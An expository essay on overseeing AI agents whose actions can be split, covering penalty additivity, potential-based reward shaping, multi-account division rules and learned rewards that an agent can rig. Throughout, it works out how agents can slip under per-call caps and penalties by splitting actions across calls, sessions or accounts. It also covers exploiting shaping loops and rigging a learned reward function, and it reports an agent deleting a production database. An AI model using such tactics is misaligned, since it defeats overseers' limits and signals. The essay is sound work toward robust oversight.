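# Path-independent oversight of agents that can split their actions

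## What it means to split an action, and when a signal notices

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, such as querying a database, sending a message, running code or moving money. Most current agents use a large language model to choose their actions. The overseer is whoever is responsible for the agent's conduct: a person, a company or sometimes another program. The overseer usually attaches a signal to what the agent does. In training, the signal may be a reward or a penalty. In use, it may be a limit on payment size, or a classifier that marks each request as acceptable or not.

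Many of these signals apply to one action at a time, which is a problem because an agent can often reach the same outcome through one large action or many small ones. Splitting means reaching an outcome through more and smaller steps, or through steps spread over several sessions, accounts or agents. It need not involve bad intent. An agent may work in batches because the database times out on large requests, and an agent in training will drift towards whatever behaviour has the lowest total penalty, without planning to deceive anyone. Path-independent oversight tries to base the verdict on the outcome, regardless of how the agent reached it.

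### One deletion, cut three ways

Suppose a company keeps 1,000 customer records in a database and gives an agent permission to delete them. The *state* is everything about the database that matters to the overseer at one moment, which for now is the set of records present. A *step* is what the overseer counts as one action by the agent, here one call to the database. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and steps in one run.

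Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder said that a coding agent deleted the production database and all volume-level backups in a single call, as Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists reservations and customer records among the losses. A limit on the number of calls would not have helped, since one call did all the damage.

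The overseer decides what counts as a step. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe an agent's run as a sequence of discrete steps (a call to a language model, a call to a tool, a delegation to another agent) and treat how finely to divide the run as a design choice. The language model determines the number of steps only during the run, and the researchers have seen runs with a handful of steps and others with thousands.

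The agent can delete all 1,000 records in one call, in ten calls of 100, or in 1,000 calls of one record each. The database ends up empty every time. The table shows the totals for five simple signals. For each signal, the overseer scores every call separately and then adds up the scores.

| Signal on each call | One call of 1,000 | Ten calls of 100 | 1,000 calls of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 records | blocked | allowed | allowed |
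| Square of the number deleted | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Square root of the number deleted | about 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flat fee of 1 per call | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Number deleted (linear) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The cap restricts the agent only when it deletes the records in a single large call. Under the squared penalty, the agent can cut its total penalty a thousandfold by deleting records one at a time, while under the square-root penalty it does best to delete them all at once. Only the linear penalty gives the same total however the agent splits the deletion.

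All four numerical penalties agree in the last column because each assigns 1 to the deletion of a single record. An overseer who counted row deletions inside the database, instead of calls to it, would therefore get a total of 1,000 from every formula, however the agent split the action. Counting individual deletions removes the problem of splitting, but only by making every penalty the same as the linear one.

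### The additivity rule

Write f(x) for the penalty on a step that deletes x records. An agent that means to delete x + y records can do it in one step at a price of f(x + y), or in two steps at a price of f(x) + f(y). So if

f(x + y) > f(x) + f(y),

splitting pays, and if the inequality runs the other way, merging pays. Mathematicians call functions of these two kinds superadditive and subadditive. (For a reward the directions reverse, since the agent wants the total high.) The square is superadditive: (x + y)² exceeds x² + y² by 2xy, which is exactly what the agent saves by making the cut. For any power p, cutting n records into k equal calls gives a total of

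k · (n/k)^p = n^p · k^(1−p),

which falls as k grows if p is above 1, rises if p is below 1, and does not move at p = 1. A cap belongs with the superadditive penalties, as an extreme case: the price is zero up to 100 records and prohibitive beyond.

Neutrality requires f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all sizes x and y, which is Cauchy's functional equation. For whole records, the penalty for two is f(1) + f(1), the penalty for three adds another f(1), and the penalty for n is f(n) = n · f(1), so it is linear. Sizes can also be fractions, as with sums of money or hours of computing time. If q equal parts make up a whole number m, then q · f(m/q) = f(m) = m · f(1), so f is linear on fractions too. Over all real numbers the equation has other, wildly irregular solutions, but they are ruled out if f never falls as the size grows. In that case, the value of f at any real number lies between its values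 at the fractions just below and just above, so it must also lie on the line f(x) = x · f(1).

A fixed penalty on each call can discourage very small calls without removing the incentive to split. Suppose the penalty on each call is the square of its size plus 10,000. An action of size 1,000 then incurs a total penalty of 1,010,000 as one call and 10,001,000 as 1,000 calls of size 1. The minimum is 200,000, which the agent gets by splitting the action into ten calls of size 100. Something similar happens in practice even where nobody sets a fixed penalty, since each call takes an agent time and computation.

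A linear penalty can treat some records as more important than others, because the overseer can give each record its own weight and add up the weights. But it cannot make the thousandth deletion count more than the first merely because it comes later. This is restrictive, since a company that can tolerate losing ten records may not survive losing all of them. The linearity requirement covers only penalties that depend solely on the size of the step, so it does not apply to a penalty that also depends on how many records are already missing.

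### Two properties that are easy to confuse

A signal is *split-invariant* if its total is the same however the agent cuts a given route into steps. The linear penalty is split-invariant, and so is the number of deletions. A split-invariant total can still depend on which route the agent takes. If the agent deletes 100 records and then restores them from a backup, the database is back where it began, but the number of deletions is 100. If the agent does this ten times, the number is 1,000.

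By contrast, the number of records missing from the table rises to 100 after the deletion and returns to zero after the restoration. This signal is *path-independent*, meaning its total depends only on the first and last states. A car's odometer and an altimeter differ in the same way, since a drive over a mountain and back home increases the odometer reading but leaves the altimeter reading where it started.

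Path independence is a stronger condition than split invariance. Cutting a route into smaller steps doesn't change where it starts or ends, so every path-independent signal is also split-invariant. The converse is false, because the deletion count is split-invariant but depends on the path. This difference matters when an overseer decides what to measure. If the worry is that customers will find their data gone at the end of the month, a restored record is as good as one that nobody touched. If each deletion interrupts a customer's service for an hour, the overseer wants to know how many deletions there were.

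Both properties depend on what the overseer includes in the state. If the state includes the database's log of past operations as well as its records, deleting and restoring 100 records no longer leads back to the starting state, because the log has grown. The overseer can then get the number of deletions from the final state alone. A counter of deletions is the simplest monitor that keeps a history. It makes information about the path part of the state, provided that the agent cannot edit the log.

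### The loop test

A theorem gives an exact test of path independence for a *step-based signal*, one that the overseer computes from each step on its own. The signal is path-independent exactly when its scores sum to zero around every closed loop, and each score is then the difference between two values of a single function of the state. The sum is a plain one, without the discounting of later rewards that is common in machine learning. For example, the table is complete in state A of the database, a batch of 100 records is missing in state B, and another 100 are missing as well in state C. The agent can go from A to C by deleting both batches at once, or through B by deleting one at a time. Either route becomes a closed loop if the agent then returns to A by restoring all 200 records in one step.

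Suppose first that the score is path-independent. Going around the loop A, B, C, A once starts and ends at the same state as going around it twice, so both routes have the same total score. If one trip around the loop scores L, then 2L = L, so L is zero.

Now suppose that every loop sums to zero. Let p be the total for the direct route from A to C, q the total for the route through B, and r the score for the restoration from C back to A. Either route followed by the restoration is a loop, so p + r = 0 and q + r = 0, and therefore p = q. The same argument applies to any state X from which the agent can return to A, so the total from A to X depends only on X and not on the route. Let Φ(X) be this total, with Φ(A) = 0. A route to B followed by the step from B to C is a route to C, so the score for that step must be Φ(C) − Φ(B).

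The function Φ is a *potential*. Adding up the scores along the route through B gives

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] = Φ(C) − Φ(A),

where the intermediate term Φ(B) cancels. This cancelling, known as telescoping, works for a route of any length, and it completes the circle: a score that is the difference of a potential is path-independent. The vocabulary comes from physics, where a conservative force such as gravity does the same work along every route between two points.

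The next table shows the test results for four penalties. In the squared case, restoring records subtracts as much from the total penalty as deleting the same number in one call would add.

| Step score | A to B: delete 100 | B to C: delete 100 | C to A: restore 200 | Round the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the step's size, with refund | 10,000 | 10,000 | −40,000 | −20,000 |
| Number of deletions | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
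| Change in the number missing | 100 | 100 | −200 | 0 |
| Change in the square of the number missing | 10,000 | 30,000 | −40,000 | 0 |

The squared penalty with refunds can reward an agent as well as fail to deter it. An agent that deletes in two halves and restores everything in one step gains 20,000 each round and leaves the database unchanged, and it can repeat this without limit.

The signal in the last row addresses the complaint about linearity because its potential is the square of the number of missing records, so each further deletion adds a larger penalty than the one before. If the agent deletes everything in ten calls of 100, the penalties are 10,000, 30,000, 50,000 and so on, up to 190,000. They sum to 1,000,000, the same as the penalty for a single call. An overseer can therefore penalise large losses more than proportionally without splitting changing the total, as long as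 the penalty is a *state-based signal*, which the overseer computes from the state reached or from the difference between two states.

The same theorem appears in fields outside oversight. In game theory, *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) states it for the gains that players make by changing their strategies one at a time. A single potential accounts for all those gains if and only if they sum to zero around every simple closed path, meaning one that repeats no state before it closes. Simple paths are enough because any other closed path can be split into them. *Defensive Rebalancing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) has a version for exchange rates between digital tokens. If no trader can profit by swapping tokens in a circle, the rates around every circle multiply to 1, and each token has one consistent value. Taking logarithms turns the products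 into sums and the values into a potential.

Deletions are often permanent. When they are, the agent can never return to A, so there are no loops to test, and the squared penalty would pass because there was nothing to check. The test should instead compare two routes that have the same start and end. Equivalently, it can follow one route forwards and the other backwards, reversing the sign of every score on the way back. For deleting 200 records, the squared penalty is 40,000 if the agent deletes them all at once and 20,000 if it deletes them in two batches of 100. The loop therefore sums to 20,000 rather than zero, and the penalty fails the test, as it should.

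To catch splitting, the overseer has to compare routes of unequal length, such as the single step from A to C and the two steps through B. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares only routes of equal length. It works with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards, and assumes endless trajectories and discounted rewards. It tests rewards on "diamonds", pairs of two-step routes that share a start and an end, and proves that where any two steps from the same state can be completed to a diamond, agreement on all diamonds guarantees path independence in the paper's sense. This test suits the paper's purpose, but it misses splitting. A flat fee per call passes on every diamond because both routes make two calls, even though the undiscounted total of such fees depends only on the number of calls.

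Comparing one step with two is still not enough. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (Lim, 2015) gives the example of four states in a ring with no shortcut across it. Suppose each clockwise step scores 1 and each anticlockwise step scores −1. The ring contains no triangles, so a check on triangles finds no fault, but a full clockwise turn scores 4, so no potential exists. In the database, the four states could be a complete table, one without batch 1, one without either batch, and one without batch 2. Deleting batch 1 and then batch 2 scores 2, while deleting them in the opposite order scores −2. The score depends on the order of the steps even though nobody has split a step, and only a check around the full loop detects this.

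### Splitting over accounts, sessions and agents

So far, one agent has done all the deleting, and the overseer has known it. Splitting over time is the easier case, because the overseer can keep a running total for that agent. Suppose the penalty is the square of the number of records an account has deleted to date. If one account makes ten calls that delete 100 records each, the penalty is 1,000,000, the same as for a single call that deletes 1,000. If ten accounts delete 100 records each, the penalties add up to 10 × 10,000, or 100,000, because the overseer has ten totals and no reason to add them together before squaring. The overseer lacks *linkage*, the ability to tell that separate steps, sessions or accounts belong to one undertaking.

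An overseer using a linear penalty doesn't need to link the accounts as long as the same party bears all their charges, since ten charges of 100 add up to 1,000 whichever accounts incur them. The overseer can also count the records missing from the table without linking accounts. But a state-based signal like this count doesn't determine whom to charge. Under the penalty on the square of the number missing, the account that deletes the first 100 records is charged 10,000, and the account that deletes the last 100 is charged 190,000. If one user controls all ten accounts, the total is right and the split between accounts doesn't matter. But if the last account belongs to a stranger doing a routine clean-up, the stranger is charged mostly for what others did.

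Separate agents can also produce a violation together without a common plan. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution that keeps its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent looks up data on a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer may include information that the advisory agent should not hold alongside the deal data. Each agent stays within its permissions, and neither agent's own trajectory contains the violation, so Kaptein and colleagues conclude that an overseer needs a record shared across agents.

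Economists encountered the problem of multiple identities in bankruptcy, where creditors divide an estate too small to pay them all. The same arithmetic applies when an overseer permits 600 deletions a day in total and two accounts each request 600. Equal shares give each account 300. If the user behind one account opens another and requests 300 from each, all three accounts get 200, so that user gets 400 in total. If the overseer equalises the shortfalls instead, each of the three accounts gets 200 less than it requested, and the user with two accounts gets only 200 in total. Division in proportion to the requests gives that user 300 with either one account or two.

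The additivity rule also applies to shares of a fixed total. O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given symmetry, continuity and two other mild conditions, proportional division is the only rule under which splitting a claim among new and possibly fictitious claimants, or merging several claims, never changes the total award for those claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) reviews that result and its successors. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) studies a continuous family of rules that runs from equal awards to equal losses. Claimants cannot gain by merging under rules in the half nearer to equal awards, or by splitting under rules in the half nearer to equal losses. Proportional division, where the halves meet, is the only rule that prevents both kinds of gain.

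Proportional division invites exaggeration. If one account needs 300 deletions and another requests 600, the first can raise its share from 200 to 300 by also requesting 600. Zumer and colleagues prove that claimants report honestly under this rule only if proving a true claim costs them nothing and each unit of a false claim costs at least as much as the unit is worth.

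## Potential-based reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent looks for an optimal policy, which maximises the expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward that arrives after t steps multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step and 8.1 after two.

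Learning is slow when rewards are rare, because the agent may wander for a long time before it receives one. Designers therefore often add a second reward for progress toward a goal, a practice known as reward shaping. The agent trains on the sum of both rewards, but the designer still judges it by the original one. This is risky because the added reward can change which policy is best.

### A bicycle that went in circles

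Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

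Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the last move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route from the first position therefore earns 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions raises this to 106, but a move forwards and back again then earns 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that goes back and forth 1,000 times before finishing collects 1,106, and one that never finishes can collect any amount.

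A penalty of 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this. Going forwards and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the bonus was added. This is equivalent to giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. If the goal also has potential 9, every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9 in reward, however much the agent wanders.

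### The shaping term and the theorem

The paper that Klassen presents, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), turns this cure into a general rule. For a step from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function of the state. The factor γ makes the terms cancel under discounting. Over two steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀),

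and each further step removes one more intermediate term, so T steps add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Suppose the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ stays within a fixed range. Then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total. The agent can't change the state it started in, so this amount is the same for every policy. Adding a shaping term of this form therefore leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, which is the first half of the theorem.

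Klassen's slides give a proof that also covers environments where chance affects the next state. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

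Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the same task with the shaped reward R + F. The shaped value of an action is therefore its old value minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so their ranking doesn't change. The identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one, so shaping doesn't change how far a policy falls short of the optimum.

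Without discounting, the result also requires an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives no more rewards, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1. The potential there must be zero for the identity to hold exactly. In the bicycle example, the potential at the goal is 9, but this causes no problem because all routes end at the same goal.

In the second half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues show that the potential-based form is also necessary. Unless the designer knows something more about the task, any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best. Suppose two endless routes start from the same state, and an added reward gives the first route 2 more than the second, so this reward cannot be a difference of bounded potentials. In a task where the original reward gives the second route 1 more than the first, the second route is better,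 but the shaped reward puts the first ahead by 1. A designer who needs shaping to be safe in every environment must therefore rule out such differences.

The original proof assumes that the designer cannot rule out any state leading directly to any other. Jenner and colleagues assume much less ignorance. Their designer may know that many transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose among those that remain. For example, if the designer knows that a robot moves across a grid one square at a time, but not where the walls are, the only safe additive reward is still shaping by a bounded potential. A designer who knows the task fully can safely transform the reward in more ways. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal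 policies of a given task.

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but not that the agent will learn them quickly. A poor potential can slow learning and waste the agent's exploration (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). A good one approximates the best return available from each state. If it matched that return exactly, the best shaped return from every state would be zero and the agent would have almost nothing left to learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning updates as using the potential as the agent's initial value estimates.

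### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues express these results in a version of vector calculus for decision processes. States are points, possible steps are arrows between them, and the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the discounted gradient of Φ. The return along a trajectory corresponds to a line integral, which in physics gives the work a force does along a path.

They call a reward *conservative* if any two endless trajectories from the same state have the same return. They prove that a reward is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential. Endless trajectories have no final state, so the definition only requires them to share a starting state.

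A second definition is closer to the physical idea. A reward is *finitely conservative* if any two finite trajectories with the same start, end and length have the same return. The lengths must match because of discounting. Even a pure shaping term adds up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which changes with the number of steps T unless the final potential is zero. Without this requirement, the definition would exclude nearly every reward, including the shaping terms it is meant to describe.

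The finite condition is weaker than the endless one, and sometimes too weak to be useful. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a road that forks at zero and runs forever in both directions, with no way back. At most one route connects any two places on it, so every reward is finitely conservative, including one given for turning right.

The same road shows why the potential must be bounded. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 everywhere on the left, 1 at the fork, and 10/9 times larger with each step to the right. A step to the right from a place with potential Φ then scores 0.9 × (10/9)Φ − Φ = 0. The first step to the left scores 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and later ones score 0. These scores still have the form of a difference of potentials, but they amount to a fixed penalty of 1 for turning left, which can change which way the agent should go.

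### What discounting does to splitting

This dependence on length is a serious problem for an overseer because splitting an action changes the number of steps. With γ = 0.9 and a potential that rises from 0 to 10, one step earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Two steps earn 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, regardless of the intermediate state's potential, and ten steps earn about 3.49. A finite discounted sum of shaping terms is therefore not split-invariant, even though each term is computed from a potential.

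The difference disappears if rewards are summed over infinitely many steps. An agent that stays in a state of potential 10 scores 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step, and these penalties eventually cancel the reward it received on arrival.

| Steps from potential 0 to potential 10 | Total on arrival | Total while staying there forever | Endless total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | −9.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.10 | −8.10 | 0 |
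| 10 | 3.49 | −3.49 | 0 |

Now suppose the potential measures harm and falls from 0 to −10 when the agent does some damage. All the signs in the table reverse. If the overseer stops counting on arrival, the penalty is 9 for one step but only 3.49 for ten, so the agent does better by splitting its action. If the overseer counts forever, the net penalty is zero, because the agent slowly recovers the whole penalty by staying where it is. This follows from the theorem that shaping never changes which policy is best, which means shaping can't deter an agent from a policy that the original reward favours. A deterrent has to leave the final potential in the total. Without discounting, the change in potential is −10 on every route, and the overseer can keep it as the penalty.

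Loops also behave differently under discounting. The loop test for plain sums requires the scores around a closed loop to add up to zero, and discounted shaping terms usually don't. If an agent leaves a state of potential −10 and returns to it in two steps, it earns

0.81 × (−10) − (−10) = 1.9.

This loop resembles the bicycle's circle, but it gives the agent no advantage, because the total shaping reward over an endless run is 10 on every route. Going round forever earns 1.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 10. Moving at once to a state of potential 0 and staying there also earns 10, all of it on the first step. Going round once before moving to that state earns 1.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theorem implies only that no cycle is profitable relative to the original objective, not that a cycle generates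 no shaping reward, as is sometimes said. The distinction matters when an overseer stops counting early, because after one circuit the agent has received 1.9 for returning to where it started.

One possible repair is to discount by elapsed time instead of by the number of steps. Let γ be the discount for one hour, and let a step that takes d hours score γ^d Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Every score is then discounted by the hours that have passed since the start. For two steps of d₁ and d₂ hours, the total is

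[γ^(d₁) Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ^(d₁)[γ^(d₂) Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ^(d₁+d₂) Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The result depends on the total time but not on the number of steps. A rise in potential from 0 to 10 over two hours earns 8.1, whether the agent makes one call or two hundred. The original reward must use the same clock, or splitting would still change the agent's total. For an endless run, the agent must also be unable to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.

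This repair gives the same total to all routes between the same states that take equally long. Delay still changes the total, and splitting often causes delay. To correct for this, the overseer can read the total at a fixed deadline and score any waiting time as a step. Suppose the deadline is ten hours after the start and the agent does damage that lowers the potential from 0 to −10. If it does the damage in the first hour, it receives a penalty of 9 and regains 5.51 while waiting, for a net penalty of 3.49. If it does the same damage in the last hour, the penalty is also 3.49. With a fixed deadline, γ^T is the same for every route, so the total depends only on the first and last states. However, the overseer must choose the deadline in advance and keep a clock that the agent cannot alter.

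### Where a run ends

Many tasks end, and then the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains. If different endings have different potentials, the shaping can change the agent's choice between them. Suppose an agent in a state with potential 0 can finish in one step in two ways. The first ending gives a reward of 5 and has potential 0, while the second gives a reward of 4 and has potential 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped totals are 5 and 13, so the agent prefers the worse ending.

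The usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, so that the last step cancels the shaping reward from earlier steps. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with this condition for runs that end, and adds that if the agent learns its potential, the designer has to impose the condition explicitly, because training does not guarantee it.

Subtracting all of an agent's shaping rewards on the last step cancels them exactly in theory, but the penalty can be enormous, and an agent that has to cope with it may learn nothing. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that gives an agent bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states and then subtracts them all on the last step. If the bonuses have a discounted total of U, the penalty after N − 1 earlier steps has to be U/γ^(N−1), which is about 23,000 times U when γ = 0.99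 and the delay is 1,000 steps. In one run of each of the method's two versions on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, the agent never scored a point. A related method subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. It worked best with a delay of one step, but even then its agents scored less than agents with an uncorrected exploration bonus.

### Potentials that change or remember

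An overseer may want to revise the potential during a run, for example after discovering that some state is more dangerous than it seemed. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem survives if the shaping term is

γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s),

where the subscript is the time at which the agent is in the state. The cancellation works because the potential on arrival at a state is also the potential on departure from it. Suppose instead that the overseer scores an arrival with a potential of 5 and, before the next step, raises the potential of that state to 8. The agent then loses 3, before discounting, for something it did not do. Bahrpeyma finds the same hazard in algorithms that store old steps and learn from them again. If the algorithm updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old value for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the standard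 form for the moment, but the agent then faces a new shaping problem after each revision.

The potential can also depend on the action, as Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003. The total shaping reward over an endless run is then −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. This shaping affects the ranking of actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates before comparing them.

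Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a method meant to avoid this correction. It turned arbitrary expert advice into an action-dependent potential that the agent learned as it went, and they claimed that starting the potential at zero was enough to preserve the optimal policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this claim is wrong, because the starting value is the right correction only for the first state and action of the run. At any later time t, the agent must add back the current potential Φ_t(s, a), which is no longer zero.

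They tested this on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Under the 2015 method, the agent failed to settle on the optimal route, even when the researchers made it explore more. With the correction, it found the route despite the bad advice. But when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without any advice, so the correction repaired the proof but removed the benefit that motivated the method. Behboudian and colleagues then proposed leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training.

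If the state includes the agent's history, as with the database's log of deletions, a potential that depends on that history is an ordinary potential, and the guarantee applies to the enlarged state. According to Bahrpeyma, this works without difficulty when the potential depends on a fixed timetable or on a summary that evolves by its own rules. If the potential depends on the learner's changing value estimates, the guarantee for the enlarged process does not imply that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original task. Lidayan and colleagues (2025), whose work Bahrpeyma reviews, use potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced. They prove that, for agents that learn how to learn across many tasks, shaping preserves the best learning algorithm exactly when it uses such a potential. Their guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning is weaker. If the potential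 is bounded and only increases during training, the policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal.

### Preserving the best policy without a potential

Forbes and colleagues also show that a reward can preserve the optimal policies without being a difference of potentials. For example, if one action is already better than every alternative, a small bonus for taking it changes the agent's total reward but not its choice. Their method, ADOPS, estimates the original reward and the exploration bonuses that each action will earn. If the bonuses would make an inferior action look as good as the current policy, ADOPS lowers them, and if they would make a good action look inferior, it raises them. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

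This does not contradict the necessity half of the theorem, because that half is about rewards that must be safe in every environment, while ADOPS relies on estimates from the particular task. Its proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. In Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs for each method, all three tested versions of ADOPS scored higher than the earlier methods with a guarantee, and one also beat the uncorrected exploration bonus by a statistically significant margin.

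The result shows that a signal can leave the best policy unchanged without giving the same total on every route to the same state, two goals that the 1999 theorem joins together. An overseer who needs an accurate account of what the agent has done therefore cannot use ADOPS for that purpose, even if it guides learning well.

Deep learning weakens the link between theory and behaviour in another way. Adding a constant c to every potential adds (γ − 1)c to each step and, over an endless run, −c to every total. This shift is irrelevant in theory, but according to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it can measurably improve learning when a neural network estimates the values.

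### The original reward keeps its path dependence

All these guarantees concern only the term that the designer adds. If the original reward favours splitting, the shaped reward favours it just as much. For example, the squared penalty on deletions is 999,000 higher for emptying the table in one call than for deleting one record at a time. Both routes start with a full table and end with an empty one, so an undiscounted shaping term adds the same amount to both totals and leaves the difference unchanged, whatever the potential.

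No choice of potential can make a path-dependent reward path-independent. If the sum of the original reward and a shaping term were path-independent, subtracting the shaping term would leave a path-independent reward, so the original would already have been path-independent. Jenner and colleagues give a more precise version of this result for finite sets of states. Once the designer has assigned weights to states and steps, every reward is the sum of a shaping term and a unique remainder, and further shaping changes only the shaping term. To remove an incentive to split actions, an overseer therefore has to change the original reward rather than add shaping to it.

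### Rewards that the agent learns as it works

So far, the designer has fixed the reward function before the agent starts. Some agents instead learn their reward function while operating, for example by asking people what they want. The path the agent takes can then affect both which reward function applies at the end and how much reward the agent gets under it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies when an agent can exploit this.

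Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever reward function the answer implies. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine yields 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the reward function by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ), which gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, such that

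P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they have no other effect on the reward function. In the example, the process is uninfluenceable if the child knows that the parents agree but does not know on what. Asking either of them then uncovers a fact that was there already.

A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that after any partial history, the average of the reward functions the agent may end up with is the same for every policy. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the outcome depends on whom the child asks.

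Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward functions and hence the same optimal behaviour. But an agent can still manipulate its reward a good deal without changing the average. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The probability that it is rewarded for a white win stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

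An agent with a riggable process can make a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, although asking her is worse under both reward functions. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. For any riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does.

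The researchers illustrated these failures on a grid of twelve squares, with money in one place, a stethoscope in another and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose correct reward function was the one the mother would state if the agent went straight to her. The table gives the value of each agent's learned policy and, for the ordinary agent, also that policy's value by the mother's standard.

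| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own standard | Value by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

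In the first case, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because, until someone answers, its reward function remains an even mixture of the two and the money still counts for half. In the third, the agent gets less than half of what it believes it is getting, even though the process is unriggable.

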